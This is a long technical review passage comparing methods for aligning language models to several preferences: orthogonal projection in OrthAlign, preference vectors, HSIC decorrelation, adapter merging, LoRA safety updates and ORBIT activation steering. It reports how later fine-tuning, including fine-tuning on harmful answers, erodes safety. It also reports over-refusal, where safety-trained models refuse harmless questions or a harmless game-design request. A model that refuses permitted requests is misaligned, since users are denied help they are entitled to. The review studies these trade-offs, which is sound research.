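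Theorem 1 adds the second-order term. Under the same assumptions,

g(θ + Δθ) − g(θ) ≤ ½ λₘ₊₁ ‖Δθ‖²

and over several updates the total change is at most the sum of these bounds. With λₘ₊₁ = 0.1 and an update of length 0.5, the bound is 0.0125. But a higher g means a safer model, so the theorem limits how much safety can *rise*. What a developer needs is a limit on how far it can fall.

The assumptions rule out a fall in the safety score, because the first-order term is zero and the second-order term can't be negative. This is implausible for a model that has just finished safety training, which should be near a maximum of the score, where the curvature is zero or negative and moving away lowers the score. Lin and colleagues did not correct this error when they revised the preprint on 30 September 2025. Treating g as a safety loss, where lower is better, would fix it. The theorem would then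 limit how far the loss can rise, and non-negative curvature would be a reasonable assumption near a minimum.

The corrected theorem still wouldn't apply to the algorithm, which never computes H. OrthAlign protects the output directions of a LoRA update, but the paper does not show that the safety score curves most in these directions. Safety may not have its own directions, since Ponkshe et al. (2026) found in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that it is highly entangled with the directions a model uses for learning in general.

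Theorem 2 has two parts. The first concerns the spectral norm of a matrix, which is its largest singular value and the most it can stretch an input. If every update has a spectral norm of at most τ, then after T updates

‖W + ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_T‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + Tτ

So no layer can suddenly become much more sensitive to its input. This follows from the triangle inequality whether or not the updates are orthogonal, but it does not show that the model stays harmless.

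Lin and colleagues say the bound for the whole model also grows linearly, but the usual bound for a stack of layers is the product of the layers' norms, which grows faster. With two layers of norm 1 and τ = 0.1, this product rises from 1 to 4 after 10 updates and to 9 after 20. Lin and colleagues give no value for τ in their published training settings, and they don't test the effect of the limit in any of their experiments.

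According to the second part, if the updates are orthogonal to each other, the squared length of their sum equals the sum of their squared lengths. For example, the updates (3, 0) and (0, 4) add up to (3, 4), whose squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. A second update of (−3, 4) would instead erase the first, leaving (0, 4). Orthogonality therefore guarantees that the first preference's weight change survives, but the behaviour it produced may still be lost, as in the refusal example.

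### Three preferences in turn

Lin and colleagues started from Llama-3-SFT and Mistral-7B-SFT, two small models with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They trained each on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, with 10,000 examples per stage. The harmlessness data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the helpfulness and truthfulness data came from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. They trained all the weight matrices in the harmlessness stage, but only those in the attention layers in the later stages. Later training therefore could not have changed the harmlessness updates outside the attention layers, even without projection.

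Harmlessness is the share of answers to AdvBench requests that the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged harmless. Helpfulness is a win rate on AlpacaEval, where the judge was told to ignore harm. Truthfulness is a score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers in a fixed list, so it doesn't test what the model writes. None of these tests was designed to detect over-refusal, and the study doesn't test mathematics or programming.

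The competing methods were:

- plain DPO
- MODPO, which adds the other objectives' rewards to the DPO loss
- SPO, which does the same for one preference at a time
- RSDPO, which samples eight answers per prompt and trains on the pair with the largest reward gap
- Soups, Knots and TSV-M, which merge separately trained models

The table compares OrthAlign with plain DPO and with whichever of the other six methods scored highest on each measure. All scores are percentages.

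| Model, data and objective | Starting model | Plain DPO | Best of the other six | OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback: harmless | 46.73 | 52.69 | 82.30 (Knots) | 87.30 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback: helpful | 50.00 | 70.93 | 71.92 (RSDPO) | 71.57 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback: truthful | 53.41 | 67.03 | 65.79 (MODPO) | 66.58 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2: harmless | 46.73 | 51.92 | 87.11 (Knots) | 91.34 |
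| Llama, HelpSteer2: helpful | 50.00 | 72.91 | 70.80 (RSDPO) | 68.83 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2: truthful | 53.41 | 66.50 | 63.66 (Knots) | 67.69 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback: harmless | 20.19 | 27.11 | 71.87 (RSDPO) | 78.00 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback: helpful | 26.83 | 72.91 | 75.51 (SPO) | 75.51 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback: truthful | 43.03 | 66.55 | 65.13 (TSV-M) | 65.28 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2: harmless | 20.19 | 39.23 | 84.03 (SPO) | 88.12 |
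| Mistral, HelpSteer2: helpful | 26.83 | 73.16 | 68.95 (RSDPO) | 67.08 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2: truthful | 43.03 | 66.01 | 65.28 (TSV-M) | 65.34 |

OrthAlign has the highest score in five of the twelve rows, including all four for harmlessness, and ties in one. Plain DPO beats it in five. Its largest losses are in helpfulness on HelpSteer2, where it trails DPO by 4.1 points on Llama and 6.1 on Mistral. OrthAlign still has the best average in all four settings because no competitor does well everywhere.

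The figures in the paper's abstract are easy to misread. The abstract reports single-preference improvements of "34.61% to 50.89%" across the three objectives, but these figures match OrthAlign's percentage-point lead over plain DPO on UltraFeedback in harmlessness alone. Lin and colleagues call them "maximum" improvements in the conference version of the abstract. The reported average improvement of 13.96 per cent matches OrthAlign's lead over the best competing method in the sum of the three scores, which is about 4.7 points per objective.

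Comparing these models with others trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness gives better evidence that OrthAlign protects harmlessness. Across the four settings, harmlessness was 6 to 24 points lower with truthfulness as a third objective under plain DPO, but only 1 to 3 points lower under OrthAlign.

Lin and colleagues also plotted the models' internal activations on 3,000 examples from the first stage, before and after the later stages. The two sets of points nearly overlapped with OrthAlign but separated with MODPO, SPO and Soups. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. Any method that changed the model less would also produce more overlap, so the plots don't show that orthogonality was the cause.

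The sample answers in the appendix are a reason to be cautious about the helpfulness scores. When asked why turkey became the official food of Thanksgiving, the OrthAlign model gave an answer several times as long as the original model's. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the rise in win rates for every method. In the truthfulness example, which is a Pinterest post about a video editor, the OrthAlign model mainly produced more advertising copy.

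### Adding projection to other methods

OrthAlign's projection can also be added to other training methods. Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama on two objectives, harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness from HelpSteer2.

| Method | Harmless, without | Harmless, with | Change | Helpful, without | Helpful, with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.24 | 93.84 | +22.60 | 60.24 | 65.71 | +5.47 |
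| MODPO | 48.46 | 79.32 | +30.86 | 67.95 | 71.02 | +3.07 |
| SPO | 71.15 | 92.88 | +21.73 | 61.24 | 67.28 | +6.04 |

The changes given here are differences between the paper's scores. The paper reports helpfulness gains of 2.32 for MODPO and 0.04 for SPO, which don't match those scores, but its average gain of 4.86 does.

The rise in helpfulness is surprising because projection removes part of the helpfulness gradient and should, to first order, slow learning. Unrestricted training may have overfitted, since it made three passes over 10,000 examples at a fairly high learning rate. In that case, a lower learning rate or a smaller LoRA might have given some of the same benefit. OGPSA's safety gains were also hard to explain to first order.

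With two objectives, OrthAlign's average score was 2.7 to 6.8 points higher than the best competing method's in each of the four settings. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 20.23 per cent on two-objective alignment, far larger than these differences.

### More free directions, less harmlessness

Lin and colleagues also tested fixed numbers of released directions, from 10 to 26, on the same Llama task, averaging five runs for each. Harmlessness fell from 93.80 per cent with 12 directions to 81.34 per cent with 26. From 14 directions onwards, helpfulness stayed between 63.59 and 65.79 per cent.

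The loss of more than 12 points in harmlessness means that helpfulness training can damage it through directions the safety update never touched. If orthogonal updates did not interfere, the number of these directions would make no difference to harmlessness. The simulated rewards showed the same pattern before any helpfulness training, falling by about half when 26 free directions were used.

A larger k therefore still gives more freedom to learn the next preference but protects the first one less. On this task the extra freedom helped little, since helpfulness did not keep rising with more directions. A preference that is harder to learn might need more of them, and the loss of harmlessness would then matter more. A developer can use the tolerance to choose a point on this trade-off, much as they would use a weight in a weighted sum.

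### Reversing the order

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues tried helpfulness first and harmlessness second, using Llama with UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.07 | 71.12 |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.69 | 61.87 |

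The averages for the two orders are close, at about 79.6 and 77.3, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the order of training. But the individual scores show that it protected the first objective much better when that objective was harmlessness. The model then kept about 95 per cent of the gain from harmlessness training alone, compared with only about 44 per cent of the corresponding gain when helpfulness came first.

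Projection may not have protected helpfulness. The paper reports the same scores for plain DPO in both training orders, 75.07 for harmlessness and 62.36 for helpfulness, but gives them different averages. The scores fit the average for the order that trains helpfulness first, so they probably belong there. If so, plain DPO preserved helpfulness slightly better than OrthAlign.

The choice of trained matrices could explain this. If Lin and colleagues kept the same settings for each dataset, helpfulness training changed only the attention matrices, while the later safety training could change every matrix. The matrices outside the attention layers would have had no earlier update to protect, so projection would not have restricted safety training there. Harmlessness may also be more durable than helpfulness. Plaut found a similar asymmetry in agents trained without projection.

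Three preferences can be trained in six different orders, and Lin and colleagues report results for only one of them.

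## Training preferences separately and combining the results

OrthAlign's result depends on which preference is trained first, and changing the balance between preferences requires retraining. A developer can instead train a separate copy of the model on each preference, then add the weight changes together, choosing how much of each to include. But each copy is trained independently, and if their weight changes overlap, combining them can weaken or exaggerate what each copy learned.

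### Adding weight changes

Let θ₀ be the weights of the starting model and θᵢ the weights after training on preference i. The update is Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the combined model is

θ = θ₀ + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + …

where the coefficients c set the strength of each preference. Ramé and colleagues brought this idea to alignment in 2023 with rewarded soups. They trained one model per reward by reinforcement learning and then averaged the models, using non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. With two preferences and equal coefficients, each update therefore enters at half strength.

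Suppose training on one preference gives the update (2, 0). Adding a second preference's update of (−1, 1) at full strength gives (1, 1), which moves the model only half as far in the first update's direction as the first update alone would. Adding (1, 1) instead gives (3, 1), which moves it 1.5 times as far. Only an orthogonal update, such as (0, 1), leaves the movement in that direction unchanged. When two updates of equal length at an angle θ are added, the model moves 1 + cos θ times as far in each update's direction as it would with that update alone. Moving further can be worse, since an exaggerated safety update may cause over-refusal.

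### Preference Vector

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use two models for each preference. They train one with DPO on the ordinary labels and the other on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so the second model learns to be unhelpful or harmful. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's gives the preference vector:

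φ = θ₊ − θ₋

The final model is θ₀ + η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂. Both coefficients η are 1 by default. The user can change either one in seconds, and a negative value reverses the corresponding preference. Liang and colleagues presented the method at EACL 2026.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal figures come from GPT-4o's judgements of answers to 817 harmless questions, and the training times are for eight H100 GPUs. BFPO is a variant of DPO.

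| Method | Helpful, reward model | Harmless, cost model | Helpful, GPT-4o (1–10) | Harmless, GPT-4o (1–10) | Refusals (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 | 31 |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 | 19 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Preference Vector | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 | 4 |

Preference Vector was the most helpful method on all three base models, but rewarded soups did better than it on harmlessness on each. Human raters ranked the two methods the same way: Preference Vector won 77.5 per cent of their comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2 per cent on harmlessness, while rewarded soups won 38.4 per cent and 58.6 per cent respectively.

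The low refusal rate seems to come from DPO. Rewarded soups used reinforcement learning, and when Liang and colleagues built preference vectors with reinforcement learning too, the refusal rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose to 69.8 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for rewarded soups.

The benefit of the swapped-label models is also uncertain. Leaving them out lowered helpfulness on Llama-3.1-8B from 2.00 to 1.45 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 1.27, but it also shortened the update. The updates from ordinary and swapped labels have a cosine similarity of −0.71, so if they are equally long, their difference is about 1.85 times as long as either. The paper doesn't test an ordinary update lengthened to match, so the lower scores may be partly due to the shorter update.

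The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues attribute the small trade-off between the two objectives to this partial agreement. If the vectors are equally long, the overlap also moves the combined model about 1.4 times as far along each vector as that vector would alone. One of their examples, in which a user asks how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store, may show a drawback of this larger shift. With only the harmlessness vector, the model responded that a real escape would fail but still suggested a game about finding a way out. With both vectors, it responded that such a game could not be designed.

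Adding more preferences produced both kinds of overlap. The table gives reward-model scores for Llama-3.2-3B after adding vectors for supportive counselling and honesty.

| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Counselling | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpful, harmless, counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
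| Helpful, harmless, honest | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The honesty vector raised helpfulness considerably, while the counselling vector lowered the other three scores and left honesty below its starting value. With all four vectors, every score was still better than the starting model's, but harmlessness had lost about a sixth of its earlier gain.

### Making the updates independent

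Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to remove the overlap during training. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

MI(X, Y) = average of log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

It is zero when X and Y are independent, because then p(x, y) = p(x) p(y). Xu and colleagues argue that updates with high mutual information tend to produce conflicting gradients, so training should keep it low. Mutual information is hard to estimate for so many weights, and they replace it with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

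HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

The matrix K contains the similarity between each pair of the m samples from one update, L contains the same for the other update, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when pairs that are similar in one update also tend to be similar in the other.

The method, MVA, works as follows:

1. Train the first preference with DPO.
2. Return to the starting model for each later preference, and minimise its DPO loss plus α times the sum of its HSIC with every earlier update.
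3. Combine the updates using many sets of coefficients, each between 0 and 1. They needn't add up to 1.
4. Score the resulting models on validation prompts and keep the Pareto-optimal ones.

The argument that independent updates interfere less is weak. The updates (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are orthogonal, so adding one does not change how far the model moves in the direction of the other. But they are not independent, because each entry of the second is the square of the matching entry of the first. HSIC can detect this dependence, so the method can penalise it even though it does no harm to first order. The method can also penalise overlap that helps. Xu and colleagues define interference as the average inner product of two objectives' gradients and treat a large value as a problem, but the objectives help each other when this value is positive.

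Their experiments nevertheless support using HSIC. They trained Llama-2-7B with rank-64 LoRA and compared the full method with versions that lacked one or both parts. The scores below are for HH-RLHF and come from two small reward models based on GPT-2.

| Version | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Plain merging | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Wider range of coefficients only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
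| HSIC only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

HSIC accounts for most of the gain. The table shows only one model for each version, though each version can produce many trade-offs, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference. MVA also had a better trade-off curve than rewarded soups, MODPO and plain DPO applied to one preference after another, on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Replacing HSIC with a penalty that only required orthogonality generally gave a worse curve. Xu and colleagues attribute this to HSIC's ability to capture nonlinear dependence, but they don't show why that should matter when the updates are simply added. Raising the penalty weight α from 1 to 50 made little difference, perhaps because even the weakest penalty had removed most of the dependence.

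### Merging with SVD

TSV-M and KnOTS work on existing updates. TSV-M applies SVD to each update and keeps only the components with the largest singular values. It then replaces the output directions from all the updates with the closest set of mutually orthogonal directions, does the same for the input directions, and rebuilds a single update. For example, it would turn two directions that are 53 degrees apart by about 18 degrees each to make them perpendicular.

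KnOTS places LoRA updates side by side and applies a single SVD to the combined matrix. This expresses every update in the same output directions, which makes the remaining parts easier to compare. KnOTS then merges those parts with an existing rule, such as one that resolves sign conflicts. If the rule is plain addition, KnOTS changes nothing, because multiplying the summed parts by the shared directions gives the sum of the original updates. Both methods scored lower on harmlessness than OrthAlign in Lin and colleagues' tests, although KnOTS came within about 5 points on Llama.

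The inventors of TSV-M also defined an interference score, which is zero when the updates' directions are orthogonal. Liang and colleagues scored their preference vectors at 0.41 for two vectors, 1.08 and 1.16 for three, and 2.33 for four. The number of pairs of vectors grows about as fast, from one to three to six, so the extra vectors probably overlap about as much as the first two did, and the score probably rises because there are more pairs.

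### Safety updates with LoRA

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that LoRA may already separate the updates from refusal training, without a special method. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, either changing all the weights or using LoRA. For comparison, they also trained all the weights on a mixture that included 12,000 general examples. All scores are percentages. WildJailbreak figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

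| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| + all weights | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| + all weights, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| + LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| + all weights | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
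| + all weights, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| + LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |

Models trained with LoRA were slightly less safe than fully trained ones but kept nearly all of their general ability. The loss of ability was larger on Mistral-7B, where MMLU fell from 56.81 to 53.36. Llama's MMLU score of 9.34 after full training is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to give an answer. Mou and colleagues found that such models frequently refused harmless instructions, so much of the apparent loss of knowledge was probably over-refusal.

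To explain the result, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. The largest cosine similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. But random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. The comparison involves about 14,000 pairs of directions across all the matrices in Llama, and the largest similarity among that many random pairs would be about 0.06. LoRA's updates are therefore about as separate from the model's main directions as random directions would be, while full training's updates overlap with them far more than chance would predict. The test also leaves out the thousands of weaker directions that the original matrix uses.

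Other measurements suggest that the direction of an update matters more than its size. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full training did, but it changed the model's activations on harmless prompts less. LoRA updates trained on finance and programming data overlapped more with the original directions and damaged general ability more.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested the idea on 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained the models to refuse harmful requests and measured safety on the 310 requests in StrongREJECT. Full training made the models safe but weakened their reasoning. With rank-4 LoRA, the best 7-billion-parameter versions matched or slightly beat the original model on AIME and two programming tests, and did slightly worse on the science questions in GPQA.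 They scored about 0.03 lower on safety than the fully trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA was as safe as the fully trained one but lost a little reasoning ability.

A simplified linear model in the same paper offers an explanation that doesn't assume LoRA finds special directions. Suppose the original task and the new one use orthogonal subspaces, but inputs for the new task also contain noise in the directions that the original task uses. Full training then erases the original solution, because responding to this noise only adds error. A LoRA of rank r can make at most r independent changes, and it has to divide them between learning the new task and erasing the old solution. If the new task needs two changes and matters much more than the noise, a rank-2 LoRA uses both for learning. A rank-4 LoRA uses the other two to erase the two largest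 parts of the original solution. This fits the finding that the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning generally declined as the rank rose from 1 to 64, although the drop up to rank 8 was very small.

If orthogonality were the main reason why LoRA preserves reasoning, enforcing more of it should help. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried this by removing from a finished update everything along the original matrix's 64 strongest output and input directions:

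ΔW ← λ(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

On the 14-billion-parameter model, the best version was safer than ordinary LoRA and scored higher on the reasoning tests AIME and GPQA. On programming, it scored slightly higher on MBPP+ and slightly lower on HumanEval+. Penalising overlap during training had no clear benefit. The projection also made the model less safe until the researchers scaled up the rest of the update by setting λ above 1, so the overlapping part had been contributing to safety.

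### Combining attributes in activations

Developers can also use activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes and leaves the weights unchanged. It usually adds a direction that separates examples with a certain attribute from examples without it. Adding several directions causes the same cancellation and exaggeration as adding weight updates. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) replace the addition with one rotation. For each attribute, they find a main direction and a second direction that captures other variation between the examples. They then use SVD to get an orthonormal basis for the space that all these directions span.

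At each token, ORBIT computes the inner product of the activation with each attribute's main direction. If the inner product is negative, the attribute needs strengthening, and ORBIT weights its main direction by the size of the inner product. It adds the weighted directions to get a target direction. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the shared space to point in the target direction, keeping its length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

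For example, suppose two attributes have one direction each, (1, 0, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (−1, −2, 5). Both inner products are −1, so the target points along (0.4, 0.8, 0). The rotation gives (1, 2, 5), which raises both inner products to 1. If the attribute directions were orthogonal, both inner products would have risen to about 1.6. ORBIT finds a compromise between conflicting attributes but doesn't remove the conflict, because the attribute directions are not orthogonal even though the basis is.

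Ghasemi and colleagues tested five conversational tones and five personality traits on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with an optional extra push after the rotation. They scored each method by the geometric mean of the attributes' improvements on a 10-point scale, counting the score as negative if any attribute failed to improve. ORBIT was the only method with a positive score in every setting, but its gains shrank as attributes were added. On Llama-3.1-8B, its score for tones fell from 2.94 with one to 0.92 with two and 0.24 with three. For traits, it fell from 2.52 to 1.67 and 1.22. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy changed by less than 3 points on most general tests. The study did not test conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness.

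### Compared with training in turn

The main advantage of combining preferences after training is that the developer can still change the balance between them. OrthAlign fixes this balance during training. Preference Vector and MVA allow later changes, but each new balance produces a new set of weights, so users with different settings need different copies of the model. ORBIT can serve all these users from one copy because it acts on activations rather than weights.

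| | Adding a preference | Loss compared with one preference alone |
|---|---|---|
| OrthAlign | One DPO run, restricted by earlier updates | Llama kept 95 per cent of the harmlessness gain and 78 per cent of the helpfulness gain |
| Preference Vector | Two DPO runs | Little when helpfulness and harmlessness are combined, but two more vectors lowered harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67 |
| MVA | One DPO run with a penalty for each earlier update, then a new search over coefficients | Each update alone works about as well as ordinary DPO, but the loss after merging is unclear |
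| ORBIT | Paired examples and a new setting for the optional push, with no training | Average improvement in tones fell from 2.94 to 0.24 with three attributes |

The OrthAlign figures are for harmlessness followed by helpfulness, its better order. The scales differ too much to rank the methods by loss.

LoRA safety updates can also accumulate over several rounds of training. Mou and colleagues split their jailbreak data into three groups and trained on them in turn. The attack success rate against Llama on WildJailbreak fell from 18.30 per cent to 10.80, 5.75 and finally 1.50 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 54.48 to 53.70. But all three rounds had the same objective, so this is an easier test than adding a preference that conflicts with earlier ones.

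Choosing the coefficients gets harder as the number of preferences grows. Liang and colleagues avoid a large search by setting every coefficient to 1, which worked well for two preferences. MVA tests the combinations, so with five possible values for each coefficient, it has to evaluate 25 models for two preferences and 625 for four.

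## Whether objectives occupy separate subspaces, and for how long

Subspace methods work only if objectives depend on different directions in the weights and continue to do so as training changes the model. They also treat perpendicular weight changes as independent, which is true only to first order.

### How perpendicular updates interact

Let L be the loss on one objective, and suppose training adds two changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, to the starting weights W. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026), a paper on combining LoRA adapters, gives the second-order expansion:

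L(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ L(W + Δ₁) + L(W + Δ₂) − L(W) + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight increases. The last term, called the cross term, contains the entire interaction between the two changes at this order.

The changes Δ₁ = (1, 0) and Δ₂ = (0, 1) have an inner product of 0, but if H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), their cross term Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ is 1. If W is at a minimum of L, either change alone raises the loss by 1, and both together raise it by 3. The interaction can also reduce the combined increase. With Δ₂ = (0, −1), the cross term is −1, and the two changes together raise the loss by only 1. The interaction disappears only when the cross term is 0. This holds for Δ₂ = (−1, 2), although its ordinary inner product with Δ₁ is −1.

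The audio-video researchers found that their two updates overlapped about as much as random updates do. This overlap limits the cross term only if the loss has the same curvature in every direction, which the researchers assume as an approximation.

Perpendicular changes can also interact inside a single layer. Suppose that, for some input, one update adds (1, 1) to a layer's output and the other adds (1, −1). These changes are perpendicular, but each affects both entries. If the output was zero before and the next operation squares each entry, each update alone gives (1, 1), but together they give (4, 0) instead of (2, 2), the sum of their separate effects. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives the general form of this extra term, which is the entry-by-entry product of the two changes times the second derivative of the nonlinear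 function.

OrthAlign makes its updates perpendicular in this sense, so both effects may have contributed to its loss of harmlessness when it released more free directions. NSPO avoids both effects on its sampled text, where its update adds almost nothing to any layer's output.

### Candidate safety subspaces in five models

Ponkshe et al. tested whether safety has directions of its own. They used base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the aligned and base models, applied SVD and kept the k strongest output directions as a candidate safety subspace. An aligned model has learned more than safety, so they built a second set of candidates by fine-tuning base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails. As controls, they used k random directions from the same SVD and k directions from a random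 matrix.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of the new update inside the candidate subspace. The table shows the results when they kept a quarter of the directions. Mathematics is percentage accuracy on GSM8K, and harm is GPT-4o mini's average score for answers to AdvBench requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

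| Model | Maths: before | Random quarter | Strongest quarter | Whole update | Harm: before | Random quarter | Strongest quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 17 | 21 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 23 | 24 | 30 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 | 50 | 53 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 | 63 | 64 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
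| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 | 75 | 74 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 2.12 |

The strongest directions accounted for no more of the update's squared length than random ones did, whether the model had learned mathematics or harmful behaviour, but they affected behaviour more. Ponkshe et al. conclude that any learning is effective in these directions and that they have no particular connection with safety.

The symmetry is clearest on the two smallest models. On the other three, the strongest directions beat random ones by a wide margin for harm but by a point or less for mathematics. This would be expected if safety depended on those directions somewhat more than mathematics does, but the mathematics gains are too small for the comparison to show whether it does.

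In the second experiment, the researchers tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, which raised its mathematics score from 20 to 30 per cent and its harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. When they removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace, both scores fell together. Removing the strongest directions lowered the mathematics score more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm at about the same rate, so the supposed safety subspace was a worse filter than a random one.

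Some other set of directions might still have separated the two, so the third experiment compared the updates with each other. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the strongest directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces in d dimensions overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, because one builds safety and the other destroys it. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates.

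Both of those updates began from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could explain that result. The shared starting point doesn't explain why the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update in the models tuned only on safe answers.

The last experiment compared the models' activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts.

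The weight results also held for a Llama 3.2 1B model trained for safety with DPO, and no single layer of Qwen-2.5 1.5B separated safety from mathematics. On the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed steady and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 6 per cent or below, so general damage to the models and over-refusal do not explain the changes in harm.

### What this means for protecting a preference

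Ponkshe et al. infer that projection is unlikely to suppress harm without reducing usefulness by a comparable amount. When a method protects one preference while training another, the protected directions may also be the ones along which the model would learn the new preference fastest. Protecting 1 per cent of the directions removes about 1 per cent of an update's squared length, but it may remove more than 1 per cent of the update's effect.

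The experiments by Ponkshe et al. probably overstate that loss for methods such as OGPSA and OrthAlign. They removed directions from a finished update, whereas those methods project at every step, so training can still produce the same behaviour using the remaining directions. OrthAlign also protects very few directions, only 16 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix after the first stage, while the smallest subspace that Ponkshe et al. tested would have about 40. Their useful task was mathematics, not a second preference such as helpfulness or truthfulness. They also tested only linear subspaces, and finding no separate one among their candidates doesn't prove that none exists.

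Ponkshe et al.'s results seem to conflict with the nearly orthogonal LoRA safety updates that Mou and colleagues reported, but the two studies compared different things. Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the strongest directions of the original weights. They argue that an update which reads its input from unused directions doesn't disturb what the original layer does. This argument applies to one linear layer at a time and concerns abilities the model already has. Ponkshe et al. compared safety updates with later updates. Suppose the original matrix mainly uses the first two axes and safety training uses the third. Safety training then does little damage to existing abilities, but the next round of fine-tuning may also use the third axis and overwrite the safety changes. Ponkshe et al. also trained all the weights, so their updates probably overlapped more with the original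 directions than LoRA updates would.

Results on adapters for different domains make a single fixed safety subspace seem even less likely. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trained pairs of adapters for Qwen2.5-7B in eight domains, one on the domain's data alone and one on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two adapters' weights is the safety correction for that domain. Corrections from different domains had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an adapter and its own safe counterpart. Some of this difference may be training noise, because separate runs can reach similar behaviour through different weights. Despite their dissimilar weights, the corrections had much the same effect on activations across domains.

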